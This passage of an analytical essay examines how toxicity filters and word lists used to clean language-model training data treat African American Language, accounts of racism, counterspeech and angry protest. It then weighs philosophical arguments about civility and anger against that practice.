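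The study plots the differences in units of each filter's standard deviation and marks nine of the 16 as statistically significant. It gives no deletion rates, because these depend on the threshold. But when a filter deletes only the worst-scoring texts or keeps only the best, a modest difference in average scores can greatly change the share of texts deleted. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both varieties, and AAL scores half a standard deviation worse, a toxicity filter that deletes 5 percent of mainstream texts would delete about 13 percent of AAL texts. Under the same assumptions, a strict quality filter that keeps 10 percent of mainstream texts would keep only about 4 percent of AAL texts.

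The annotators' check points to a serious weakness in this result. In C4, texts with a probability above 0.8 were the least likely to contain AAL. If the same is true of RedPajama-v2, about seven in ten of the "AAL" texts in this test had no features of the dialect, and the test may have compared keyword lists and lyrics pages with ordinary prose. The lower scores that 13 filters gave the "AAL" texts would then be weak evidence of how those filters treat the dialect.

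A second test used texts of known origin: 11,787 passages of recorded conversation with AAL speakers, 10,000 hip hop and rap lyrics, and 50,000 tweets that the dialect model had classed as AAL. Eleven of the filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Since the conversations are full of AAL grammar, most filters seem to react more to the vocabulary and spelling of lyrics and social media than to grammar alone. The test included no conversations, lyrics or tweets in mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters would have kept those more often.

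### What the surviving text is like

AAL documents that stay in the training data can still portray AAL speakers unfairly. The three annotators judged 28.9 percent of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to write, and 24.5 percent stereotyping or otherwise harmful to AAL speakers. In the version of C4 not filtered with the word list, the figures were 48.1 and 40.7 percent, so the list removed much that the annotators disliked. It missed respelled and starred-out swear words, as in "He gon fuk around & drown off this?"

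These percentages depend heavily on who was asked. The annotators worked without detailed definitions, and when more than one of them rated the same text, they agreed only slightly about appropriateness (a Cohen's kappa of 0.19) and no better than chance about stereotypes (−0.02). A model may also need to read text that it should never imitate, and the question about appropriateness doesn't allow for this. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots to answer in mainstream English, but other work shows that these users suffer when a system fails to understand AAL.

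The annotators agreed much more about authorship. They thought 51 percent of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others were imitations, such as a company's invitation to "Ball out by clicking the link below". In another sign of the same imbalance, about 12 percent of the documents classed as AAL in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics.

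The word list also changed which kind of AAL survived. It made all the grammatical features the researchers tracked less common, though not equally. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less prominent afterwards. Because such features vary with region and class, the researchers suspect the list affects some AAL speakers more than others.

### A dialect is not a moral view

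The figures on dialect are weak evidence about how filtering affects the values in training text. AAL speakers disagree with one another about religion, policing and politics, so removing their dialect does not remove one side of an argument. None of these studies measured how many of the rejected AAL texts contain a moral judgement, and some of the text the dialect model labels as AAL is advertising or lists of names.

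Dialect errors remove value-laden speech indirectly. If a tenant writes in AAL that the landlord "put my ass out in January", a filter that reacts to the wording also deletes the account of the eviction and the tenant's judgement of it. A newspaper report of the same eviction might survive, but it would be in a journalist's English. Sap and colleagues point out that Twitter has been a particularly important place for Black activism, so some of the text most exposed to these errors is probably testimony and argument.

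Relaxing the filters would recover only part of the missing AAL text. The transcripts of recorded conversations did comparatively well in the second test, but transcripts like these are rare on the web. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect AAL's representation more than filtering does.

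## What happens to testimony, counterspeech and angry protest

A page of AAL may or may not contain a moral judgement, but the four kinds of text in this table usually do. The examples are invented:

| Kind of text | Example | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| First-person account of discrimination | "The agent said the flat had gone. Then I heard him say he won't rent to Muslims." | The group's name, any slur the writer reports, the accusation |
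| Counterspeech, which answers or condemns abuse | "Whoever wrote 'Muslims don't belong here' by the lifts has never met my neighbours." | The repeated abuse, the group's name |
| Angry moral condemnation | "Those bastards put a family of five on the street in January, and they knew it." | Profanity, insults, the accusation |
| Call to protest | "Meet at noon outside the housing office. We're shutting it down." | Words of conflict, accusations in slogans |

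People who report discrimination or answer abuse can't avoid a high toxicity score by being polite, because they usually have to name the group that was discriminated against and often have to repeat some of the abuse. An angry writer, by contrast, could leave out the swearing, and an organiser's announcement that gives only a time and a place contains very little that a filter would flag.

Most of the evidence on these texts comes from platform moderation, where companies decide which posts to take down, rather than from the cleaning of training data.

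### Accounts of racism

In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) ran real posts from a neighbourhood social media platform through five widely used moderation systems from major online platforms, including the latest language models at the time. The systems disproportionately flagged posts in which people described their own experiences as targets of racism.

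The systems might flag such posts simply because they are unhappy. Lee (2023) tested this in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, a doctoral thesis on the same question, by comparing accounts of racial discrimination with accounts of bad experiences that had nothing to do with race. Both algorithms and people censored the accounts of discrimination more, so general negativity is an unlikely explanation. But this comparison alone can't separate the effect of the accusation of racism from the effect of the words that tend to come with it, such as group names and quoted slurs.

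Moderation services seem more likely to wrongly flag text when it is about identity. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tests five services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, on text related to nine groups, such as women, men, Christians and disabled people. The services wrongly flagged text related to seven of the groups more often than other text, and some of those seven are not marginalised. Because people who report discrimination have to write about identity, they are still more exposed to these errors than people who complain about, say, a broken lift.

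Users of the neighbourhood platform also disproportionately flagged accounts of racism for removal. *Who Gets Flagged?*, an experiment on bias in user reporting, describes classifiers and user reports as the two main ways platforms find objectionable posts, so either can catch an account of racism. The users' behaviour matters for corpus filters too, because classifiers learn from labels that people supply. A classifier trained on these users' reports would learn to flag accounts of racism.

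In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that just witnessing this suppression gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and of their own place in it. This harm is specific to platforms, because people don't see pages being removed from a training corpus.

The researchers also tested a reframed version of the guideline for users, which reduced the silencing among people across the political spectrum. Corpus developers could use this result, because annotators follow guidelines too. Sap, Card and colleagues had similarly lowered the offensiveness ratings of AAL tweets by adding a few lines to the annotators' instructions. Revising instructions this way takes almost no work, and developers can do it before training any classifier.

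The most direct evidence from web text is limited. In their 2026 audit of filters and guardrails, Stranisci and colleagues counted 16 cases in which annotators gave first-person testimony as a reason for keeping a sentence. The 500 annotated sentences included some that no filter had flagged, so the count shows that annotators valued testimony but not how much of it the filters would have deleted.

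### Counterspeech that repeats the abuse

The evidence on counterspeech is more detailed. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers can distinguish between people who make a hateful claim and people who repeat it to reject it. The study used existing collections that pair hateful statements with replies by human experts. In one pair, the reply to "Jews are born greedy" traces the charge to medieval stereotypes. The study also used pairs of false claims and corrections, mostly about vaccines. Across 1,826 pairs of both kinds, the reply repeated a run of, on average, about three and a half words from the original.

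A perfect system would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies. The table gives the errors on the hate speech pairs:

| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, ToxiGen version | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, "toxicity" | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
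| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Perspective, "insult" | 4.4% | 61.1% |

All these percentages are multiples of one ninetieth, so the test probably used 90 pairs, which would mean Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 18 replies. The published margin of error for Perspective's rate is about 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to rank systems with similar results.

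On these pairs, Perspective's identity attack score did no better than its toxicity score, even though it seemed better suited to targeting intolerance rather than bad manners. A reply that defends Jews contains the same group name as the attack, and often part of the attack. The insult score flagged almost none of the replies but missed most of the hate.

The experts' replies are courteous, at least in the examples the researchers print, so swearing is unlikely to explain the errors. Ordinary users are often less restrained. Brookings' *Combating racism on social media* reports that answers to racist posts emphasised education and evidence on both Twitter and Reddit, but those on Twitter contained more callouts, insults and mockery. Filters would probably flag the Twitter answers more often than the experts' replies. Some counterspeech repeats none of the abuse, and filters would probably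 flag less of it.

The error rate also depended on which group the reply was about. GPT-4 flagged 12.2 percent of replies to attacks on Jews, 4.8 percent of those about Muslims, 2.2 percent of those about LGBT people and 0.8 percent of those about migrants. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the models treat the mere mention of some groups as impermissible. The gap could also reflect differences in the severity of the attacks, since a reply to a more extreme claim may repeat more extreme words.

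Quotation marks did not keep replies from being flagged either. GPT-4 flagged 28.6 percent of the replies that contained them and 7.2 percent of the others. The researchers suggest that people quote more severe language when quotation marks let them distance themselves from it. The percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the corrections of misinformation showed the same pattern.

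Blunt wording, by contrast, may have helped the GPT models. The researchers report that the models made fewer mistakes on corrections that used words such as "fake", "lying" and "misleading", which make the writer's disagreement obvious. (The paper's formulas define the two groups of texts the other way round from its discussion, probably by mistake.) If the result also holds for hate speech, clear condemnation would make a language model less likely to misclassify a text, but an older classifier trained to detect rudeness may penalise it.

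### Teaching a model the difference

To find out why the models made these errors, Gligorić and colleagues asked them whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 misclassified 20 percent of the replies to hate speech as use. Across hate speech and misinformation, it labelled 15.8 percent of the replies it misclassified this way as harmful, compared with 4.5 percent of those it correctly classified as mentions. Some replies may be hard to classify in both tasks, so this comparison does not prove that one error causes the other.

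The experiment with a remedy is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed only the prompt. They defined use and mention for GPT-4, and told it that a text is not hateful just because it mentions hateful language. They added worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step, deciding first whether the language was used or mentioned. The results were:

| GPT-4 | Original prompt | With the remedy |
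|---|---|---|
| Replies to hate speech wrongly flagged | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Hateful statements caught | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| Corrections of misinformation wrongly flagged | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| False claims caught | 92.0% | 89.6% |

The published relative changes for hate speech are consistent with wrongly flagged replies falling from 23 to 4 and correct detections falling from 67 to 65. GPT-4 could evidently make most of these distinctions, but the original prompt didn't include an instruction to do so.

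Models newer than GPT-4 may need less help. But Perspective and most small classifiers take no instructions, so a developer has to fix the labels they are trained on instead. Gligorić and colleagues quote a typical annotation question, which asks whether a text contains "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". A reply that repeats an insult does contain such language, so an annotator who takes the question literally will label it toxic. The Wikipedia labels behind Jigsaw's early work have the same weakness.

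The remedy also creates a loophole, because someone who wants to spread a hateful claim can repeat it and add a token objection. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that harmful text might survive by taking the form of counterspeech, and that people can use real counterspeech to harass political opponents.

### Angry condemnation and calls to protest

Profanity is the simplest reason angry condemnation gets a high toxicity score, but accusations without profanity have scored high too. In a social media post, Okereke listed results from when Perspective was first released. "Police kill too many Black kids" scored 80.28 percent, while "Police don't kill too many Black kids" came out as not toxic. A vow never to vote for Bernie Sanders until he apologised to Black women scored 71.43 percent, while the insult "Elizabeth Warren is a snake" came out as not toxic.

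The two sentences about the police differ only in the word "don't", so neither "kill" nor "Black" was enough for a high score. The scores may differ because "kill" without a negation was common in threats in the training comments. A classifier could learn this without learning anything about the police, but a filter that worked this way would delete the accusation and keep the denial, biasing the corpus towards one side of a political dispute.

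These are one person's examples, and probably the most striking ones. Okereke gives no score for the denial, so the two scores could have been just either side of a cut-off. Like the early score for the Obamacare sentence, these examples show that Perspective once made such errors, but not how often. Measuring the rate for a movement such as Black Lives Matter would require a large sample of its texts and a comparison sample of equally angry texts about something else.

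Word lists are a particular risk to testimony from MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment and assault, because accusers may need to use words such as "rape" that are on the older copy of the C4 list.

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues complicates the idea that filters mainly delete protest. Annotators gave the expression of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep a sentence 54 times, more often than any other reason except practical information. The paper's example accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in huge numbers of foreigners as part of a voter drive. All three guardrails flagged it as unsafe, but none of the four pretraining filters did. It contains no slur or swear word, so it had little in it to trigger the filters.

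One sentence can't establish a rate, but the guardrails' other results are consistent with it. Of the sentences that no filter flagged but Qwen3Guard classed as unsafe, 22.8 percent fell under "politically sensitive". Qwen3Guard, at least, has a separate category for political speech, while the four filters look for slurs, sexual vocabulary or toxicity. Political text in plain language may therefore be more likely to survive corpus cleaning than to get past a guardrail on a finished model.

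The example also shows that protest is hard to protect as a category. One annotator thought removing the sentence would lose "some political points of view". Other readers could see it as an angry but legitimate complaint about border policy, or as a conspiracy theory about immigrants. A rule that kept all political accusations would keep this one too.

The available example for calls to protest involves human moderators rather than classifiers. Vice's *Nextdoor Knows Its Users Are Racist* reports that moderators on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood platform, at one point regularly removed posts expressing any kind of support for the Black Lives Matter protests. Nextdoor's algorithm selected some of its most active users as moderators, who then chose others. If the moderators removed even polite support, they were objecting to the cause rather than the tone. A toxicity filter would reproduce that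 objection only if its labels came from people who shared it.

### From platforms to training corpora

The moderation findings on Perspective apply best to training data, because developers used the same service to filter corpora. A developer who applied Perspective, at the same threshold, to counterspeech like that tested by Gligorić and colleagues should expect to lose about a fifth of it. Findings on guardrails and general-purpose language models are a poorer guide to older corpora, as the sentence about asylum illustrates, but would matter more for a developer who used such a model to clean a new corpus.

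Page length also changes the result. Moderation systems usually judge one post at a time, while many corpus filters judge a whole page. On a forum page, an attack and the replies to it form a single document, so a filter that correctly detects the attack also deletes the replies, even if it would have passed each one separately. But if a classifier averages over the whole text, one quoted slur in a 3,000-word memoir may barely affect the score. The error rates for single posts could therefore understate or overstate the error rates for web pages.

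Platform moderation also affects corpora before any filter runs, because a crawler can't collect a post that a platform has taken down. User reports that lead to removals therefore affect the corpus, even though corpus filters don't use them. If the forum was readable only by members, crawlers might never have collected the accounts of racism that Lee and colleagues studied, even without moderation.

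### Hostility in polite words

Filters also make the opposite error and keep hostile text that is politely worded. In the test by Gligorić and colleagues, Perspective's toxicity score missed 33 of the 90 hateful statements. One example they print contains no rude words but denies women an equal place in politics. It complains about women who take part in political debate and calls feminism "a divisive force in society".

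*Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?* (Oh and Downey, 2025) uses Perspective to argue that incivility and intolerance should be treated separately because they have different implications for democracy.

Newer systems disagree about what counts as hateful. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some flagged hateful content that others accepted, and the differences were especially large for certain target groups. Switching filters may therefore change which groups are targeted by the hateful content that remains in the corpus.

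These misses harm the people whom the hatred targets. A report carried by IBW21, the website of the Institute of the Black World, describes internal Facebook documents on the "worst of the worst" hate speech. The documents largely confirmed civil rights groups' complaints that the hate speech left online disproportionately harmed minorities, particularly Black users. Facebook was moderating a platform, not filtering a corpus, but its failures are a reason to judge a filter by the hate speech it misses as well as the harmless text it deletes.

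The two kinds of error can be combined to see how a filter changes the balance between abuse and the answers to it. Suppose that a collection contains 100 hateful statements and 100 replies, that the filter judges each text separately, and that the error rates are those in the table of hate speech pairs:

| Filter | Hateful statements left | Replies left | Hateful share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
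| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| HateBERT, ToxiGen version | 78 | 76 | 51% |
| Perspective, "toxicity" | 37 | 80 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 91 | 18% |

Perspective deletes a fifth of the replies but almost two thirds of the hateful statements, so the remaining text is less hateful. This counts against the claim that such filters remove criticism of abuse but leave the abuse itself. The claim fits the ToxiGen version of HateBERT better, because that filter removes replies and hateful statements at about the same rate, leaving the balance between them unchanged. With any of these filters, though, the remaining hateful statements are likely to be the less obvious ones, and a model has fewer replies from which to learn what is wrong with them.

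## Whether civility rules exclude legitimate moral protest

A filter that deletes rude protest removes legitimate speech, unless protesters owe courtesy to the people they address, in which case most of the deleted text should have been written more politely. Philosophers disagree about whether protesters owe this courtesy, partly because they mean different things by civility.

### What defenders of civility ask for

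Calhoun's *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) treats civility as a basic virtue of social life, because daily exchanges can turn nasty and sometimes dangerous without it. According to Love's (2017) summary, Calhoun holds that people are civil when they display respect, tolerance or considerateness towards others. Feeling this way is not enough. A tenant who respects her neighbour but shouts at him in the lift has not been civil, because he can't tell that she respects him.

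A display of respect works only if the other person recognises it, so this kind of civility relies on shared conventions. Where conventions differ, people can mistake respect for contempt, as an outsider might when drag queens trade insults backstage. In Love's own account, which depends less on convention, civility means disputing people's ideas in ways that respect their intrinsic worth. A furious attack on a housing policy can therefore be civil if it doesn't treat the officials behind the policy as worthless.

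Teresa Bejan defends a less demanding standard of civility in *Mere Civility* (2017). The book uses seventeenth-century debates about religious toleration to examine modern ideas of civility, as Boulding explains in introducing an interview with her. One of its main figures is Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, who told his neighbours bluntly that their religions were false but defended their freedom to practise them. The minimal civility Bejan takes from him permits harsh disagreement and requires only enough restraint for people to go on living and arguing together. Critics object that this standard keeps the peace without making disagreement productive. But most angry protest would meet Bejan's standard, and a filter that deletes text for rudeness enforces a much stricter one.

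John Rawls's "duty of civility", from *Political Liberalism* (1993), concerns the reasons citizens give each other on fundamental political questions and has little to do with manners. Those reasons should be ones that people of other religions and philosophies could also accept. Someone who courteously proposes to ban a rival church solely because scripture condemns it fails in this duty, while someone who shouts that the ban would violate equal liberty does not. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan acknowledges that some liberals might think anger breaches a civic duty, but she doubts that justified anger at injustice does.

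### What abuse does to the people it targets

Civility rules also have a practical defence, because abuse drives people away. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments in six languages, left over 20 years on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors. They counted a comment as toxic if Perspective gave it at least 0.8 on any of six scores.

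For each editor who had received a toxic comment, the researchers counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before it and the 100 days after. Activity might fall after any comment, so they subtracted the change among similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic one:

Δ = (days after toxic − days before toxic) − (days after non-toxic − days before non-toxic).

On English Wikipedia, editors who received a toxic comment lost an average of 1.2 active days. In the other five languages, the average loss ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 days. The loss per person was small, but an article from the University of Technology Sydney (2023) reports that 80,307 English-language editors had received a toxic comment, which implies a total loss of about 97,000 active days, or 265 years. Newcomers were especially vulnerable. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were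 1.8 times less likely to continue editing.

These figures show an association, and the researchers acknowledge that a quarrel elsewhere on the site could have caused both the toxic comment and the drop in activity. But editors also describe abuse as a reason for leaving. In a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians that Smirnov and colleagues cite, 20 percent of those who had witnessed harassment stopped contributing for a while and 5 percent stopped altogether. Among those who experienced toxicity, women were more likely than men to stop. Abuse can therefore silence some groups more than others, and critics say filters do too.

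The study supports a rule against abusing other participants more strongly than a rule against angry language. Each comment was on the page of the editor it addressed, and many of the toxic ones contained ethnic slurs, whereas angry protest may target somebody outside the conversation. The researchers also measured several kinds of toxicity together, so they couldn't tell whether swearing alone would have had the same effect. The kind of toxicity probably matters, since Gao, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *A Crisis of Civility?* that different categories of incivility had different effects on people's engagement in online political communities. They also found that conversations that started uncivil tended to become more so, which is a reason for moderators to act early.

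### Nussbaum's case against anger

Martha Nussbaum objects to anger itself, not only to rude expressions of it. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she argues that anger always includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. As Srinivasan reports the argument, an angry person either believes that revenge will undo the harm, which is false, or wants to lower the offender's status, which is morally suspect. Nussbaum adds that anger tends to alienate possible allies and worsen conflict, even when the cause is just.

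Nussbaum makes one exception, for what she calls Transition-Anger. *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse* (Roux, 2025) describes it as closer to compassionate hope, because it aims at improvement instead of payback. She wants angry people to move on to it as quickly as they can.

Srinivasan replies that much ordinary anger includes no wish for revenge. Someone whose friend has betrayed her may want the friend to understand the pain the betrayal caused. Understanding it may hurt the friend, but the angry person doesn't want her to suffer an unrelated harm, such as a broken leg. If Srinivasan is right, Nussbaum's claim that anger is never justified applies only to vengeful anger. The objection about alienated allies still stands, because it concerns anger's effects, whether or not anger includes a wish for revenge.

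In "The Uses of Anger" (1981), about women's responses to racism, the poet and activist Audre Lorde calls anger a source of energy for change and, when people turn it into action, an act of clarification. She also thought that people who avoid other people's anger fail to learn from it. Public Seminar's *Three Values of Anger* (2017) quotes her line "Your fear of anger will teach you nothing, also."

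The philosopher Glen Pettigrove, whom Srinivasan also discusses, replies by citing psychological studies in which moral anger distorted people's judgement. In his example, a man angry about work is more likely to kick the cat when he gets home and to believe that the cat deserves it. Lorde and Pettigrove could both be right, since anger may help people notice a wrong and then make them worse at judging who is to blame.

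### Protest that its opponents called uncivil

In April 1963, Martin Luther King wrote his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" to eight white clergymen who had called the city's civil-rights demonstrations unwise and untimely. He answered that nonviolent protest deliberately creates tension to make a community that has refused to negotiate face the issue. He also criticised white moderates who cared more about order than justice.

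Martin Luther King Jr.'s "Letter from Birmingham Jail" is a better defence of disruption than of rudeness, since its tone is patient and courteous. A filter for rude language might well keep it. But King uses the word "Negro" throughout, so a filter that used the older copy of the C4 list would delete the letter.

King was also wary of angry speech. Srinivasan quotes his complaint that Malcolm X had done Black people a disservice by voicing their despair without offering a positive alternative. She replies that it is naive to think white America would have accepted King's vision without the threat of Malcolm X's defiance. Her article offers no historical evidence for this claim, which would be hard to test. If she is right, polite protest owed some of its success to angry protest, and a record that preserved only the polite protest would misrepresent how the change came about.

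Iris Marion Young's "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001) presents a debate between an activist and a supporter of reasoned public discussion. The activist argues that discussion among unequal people favours the powerful, even when everyone may attend, because existing institutions limit which options are considered. Protest outside the meeting may then be the only way to add an option. The supporter of discussion can reply that protesters who refuse to give reasons will persuade nobody who doesn't already agree with them, and that people with unjust causes can disrupt meetings too. This reply counts against refusing to give reasons, but it does not show that people must give them calmly.

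Critics also suspect that people apply civility norms selectively. *Beyond Incivility*, by the communication researcher Patricia Rossini, cites Linda Zerilli's 2014 work, among others, for the point that powerful people silence minorities by calling their protests uncivil. John Stuart Mill made a similar complaint in *On Liberty* (1859), observing that people mostly condemn invective and sarcasm when someone uses them against the prevailing opinion.

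A 2018 case shows how much judgments of civility can depend on who makes them. Stephanie Wilkinson, co-owner of a Virginia restaurant, asked President Trump's press secretary to leave. According to a 2024 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, people on the left would call this righteous incivility and people on the right would call it unrighteous incivility, while the scholars Keith and Danisch suggest that Wilkinson was civil. She thought she had been polite.

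Civility may still be a good norm despite these problems. People also misuse libel law against their critics, and the usual response is to apply the law more fairly, not to abolish it. But fair application requires somebody whose judgement all sides can accept, and Engelsberg Ideas' *On civility* asks whether that should be educated elites or the public, long-standing members of a community or newcomers. For toxicity labels, crowd workers decide, and their own beliefs affect what they find offensive.

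### Srinivasan's argument from fitting anger

Lorde defended anger by its good effects. Srinivasan grants her opponents that anger usually makes things worse, and argues that this doesn't settle whether people should be angry. Her main example is a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, in which the writer James Baldwin described what slavery and racism had done to Black Americans. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, agreed that the situation was dreadful, but warned that dwelling on it would only hurt Black people. The argument runs as follows:

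1. Reasons for anger can be intrinsic, meaning that what happened deserves it, or instrumental, meaning that anger would have good effects. An unfaithful lover who says "don't get angry, it will just make me cheat more" gives an instrumental reason against anger and ignores whether the cheating deserves it.
2. Anger is apt, or fitting, only if it responds to a real moral wrong that the angry person knows about, if that wrong is what actually motivates it, and if it is in proportion. Lifelong fury over a white lie about a meal is not apt.
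3. These conditions don't mention consequences, so anger can be apt even when it is counterproductive.
4. Apt anger has value in itself. It is a way of appreciating an injustice, which differs from merely knowing about it, as appreciating a painting's beauty differs from knowing that the painting is beautiful. It also calls on others to share that appreciation.
5. Victims of injustice whose anger would backfire must therefore choose between a fitting response and their own interests.
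6. Forcing them to make this choice is a further injustice, which Srinivasan calls affective injustice.

Srinivasan claims only that critics of victims' anger have to explain why prudence should win whenever it conflicts with fittingness. She doesn't claim that victims should always show their anger, and she worries that people who urge them to "nurse" it may be using them for a cause. Baldwin often chose restraint in his writing, but he saw the choice as a conflict between responsibilities that are "all but irreconcilable".

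She also points out that anger is often counterproductive only because of how other people respond to it. Telling victims to stay calm for that reason is like telling women to avoid alcohol so that nobody rapes them, because both put the responsibility on the victims and treat the wrongdoers' behaviour as fixed. Likewise, a forum whose moderators delete angry posts gives its members a good reason to stay calm, but that reason can't justify the rule, because the rule created it.

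In *Aptness Isn't Enough*, Paytas (2022) replies to Srinivasan. He accepts that fitting anger appraises a wrong accurately, but denies that this is enough to justify the anger. His objection would be stronger if people could register the same wrong through grief or calm determination, with less harm. Grief seems a poor substitute, because people also grieve over losses that are nobody's fault, whereas anger implies that something should not have happened. Calm determination is a better candidate, since a determined person can hold the same moral belief as an angry one.

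The remaining dispute is over step 4 and whether feeling an injustice adds anything to knowing about it. Srinivasan imagines someone who believes and does everything morality requires but feels nothing about injustice, and she thinks this person lacks something. A reader who disagrees has little reason to accept that suppressing apt anger is a sacrifice, and affective injustice requires a sacrifice.

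Another defence of civility, especially relevant to filters, is that people may feel as angry as they like as long as they don't express it angrily. Srinivasan answers that for many people, a raised voice is part of being angry. Unless they retrain themselves, allowing them to feel anger but not show it is like allowing someone to take a pound of flesh but no blood. She doesn't extend this argument to violence, which she thinks is wrong whatever the anger behind it.

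Her answer is weaker for writing, since a writer can cool down and revise before posting. Srinivasan argues that for speakers such as Baldwin and Malcolm X, finding sharp words was part of getting angry. But Baldwin could express rage without swearing, so a ban on swearing would have barely limited him. It limits people without his command of language more, and they may have just as much to be angry about.

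### Incivility and intolerance

Some researchers think civility rules target the wrong thing. In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) distinguishes politeness, which concerns etiquette, from civility, which she defines as respect for the collective traditions of democracy. Her definition of incivility includes threatening democracy, stereotyping social groups and denying people their rights, so it is close to what Rossini and most later work call intolerance.

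Papacharissi coded 268 messages from political newsgroups. In Rossini's terms, 38 were intolerant, 59 were uncivil, and 80 were at least one of the two. So 17 were both, and the other 21 intolerant messages were polite. Some of these 21 may have been mild, because Papacharissi counted even a label such as "liberal" as a stereotype if the writer used it to assign somebody to a group.

Rossini applied the distinction to a much larger sample of 12,330 comments on political news stories in Brazil in 2015, from Facebook and from news websites. Her coders marked a comment as uncivil for features of its tone, such as vulgar words or personal attacks, and as intolerant if it discriminated against people, threatened violence or denied anyone's rights. Her results imply the shares in this table. The examples are invented, apart from the view about welfare, which is hers:

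| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | "The council should limit rent rises to 3 percent a year." (58.5% of comments; a rudeness filter keeps it) | "With respect, people on welfare should not be allowed to vote." (3.7%; a rudeness filter keeps it) |
| Uncivil | "This gutless bloody council sold us out to the developers." (33.7%; a rudeness filter deletes it) | "Kick those filthy foreigners out of our building." (4.1%; a rudeness filter deletes it) |

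Suppose a filter perfectly detected incivility as Rossini's coders defined it. Out of 1,000 comments, it would delete 378, of which 337 would be tolerant and 41 intolerant. Another 37 intolerant comments would remain because they were civil, so the intolerant share of the text would fall only from 7.8 to 6.0 percent. Deleting 378 comments at random would remove about 29 intolerant ones, so even perfect detection of incivility is only moderately better than chance at finding intolerance.

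Real filters would delete fewer comments than Rossini's coders marked as uncivil. The coders included "shouting" and attacks on other people's arguments, and many such comments would score below a high threshold. The news websites had also moderated their comments, which probably removed some intolerant ones before she collected the rest.

In Rossini's sample, the odds that a comment gave reasons for its opinion were about 61 percent higher if it was uncivil and 21 percent lower if it was intolerant. Incivility was also more common where people disagreed. Rossini concludes that intolerance is more common where people agree, but her test found no significant relationship between intolerance and disagreement.

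Rossini didn't measure how the comments affected readers, so her claim that intolerance does more harm than incivility rests on democratic theory. *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance* addresses this gap with an experiment in four countries that varied tone and intolerance separately. Earlier studies that Rossini cites suggest that incivility entertains readers who enjoy heated debate and puts off those who avoid conflict.

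The table also puts some very different comments in the same cell. "You're pathetic, stop editing" is uncivil and tolerant, because it attacks one person without denying any group's rights, and the complaint about the council is in the same category. The Wikipedia study is a good reason to forbid the insult, but not the complaint. Telling them apart depends on the target as well as tone and substance. *More Than Just Shouting?* (Rossini, 2021) distinguishes rudeness towards other participants from rudeness towards political elites.

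Distinguishing impolite style from intolerant substance automatically is difficult. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* presents 13,000 political tweets that crowd workers labelled for each. The best classifiers of the time struggled to detect these categories, which often requires understanding meaning and social context.

### From a conversation to a corpus

Calhoun, Bejan, Nussbaum and Srinivasan all wrote about people dealing with one another. Applying their arguments to training text is an inference, not a research finding.

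Most of the reasons for civility are weaker when applied to a training corpus. The displays of respect that Calhoun describes need a recipient. The minimal restraint that Bejan defends keeps people in an argument, but stored text can't drive anyone out of one. An insult on Wikipedia harms the editor who reads it, and deleting a copy from a training corpus years later won't bring that editor back. The concern that angry writers alienate their allies doesn't apply either, because a corpus contains no allies.

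Part of the case against civility also applies less strongly to filters. Affective injustice arises when people have to choose between their anger and their interests, and a filter they have never heard of doesn't force that choice on them. A developer who deletes an angry post therefore doesn't do to its author quite what Buckley did to Baldwin. The main loss is to people who later rely on the model. For example, if the filter removed ordinary anger but kept the hopeful kind that Nussbaum recommends, the model would learn an inaccurate picture of how people usually react to being wronged.

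A rudeness filter is harsher than a civility rule in that it gives writers no chance to rephrase. When a moderator rejects a post for swearing, the writer can make the same complaint in politer words. But nobody tells the author of a web page that a filter has removed it from the training text, and she may have written it decades before the filter existed. The filter therefore removes her position too, even though it was meant to restrict only how she expressed it.

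Even a better classifier could not keep only justified anger, because whether anger is justified depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a landlord really evicted a family and whether the writer knew it. The same furious paragraph could be fair testimony about one landlord and slander about another. A developer who wants to keep justified anger therefore has to keep some unjustified anger too.

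The reasons for civility apply again once the model starts talking to people. A user may leave if a chatbot insults her, just as a Wikipedia editor may leave after getting a toxic comment on her page. But this is a reason to control what the model writes, not necessarily what it learns from. A mediator has to listen to angry people and still answer them calmly. Learning from rude text and learning to write it are harder to separate in a language model, because it learns by predicting its training text. How far developers can separate them is an empirical question.

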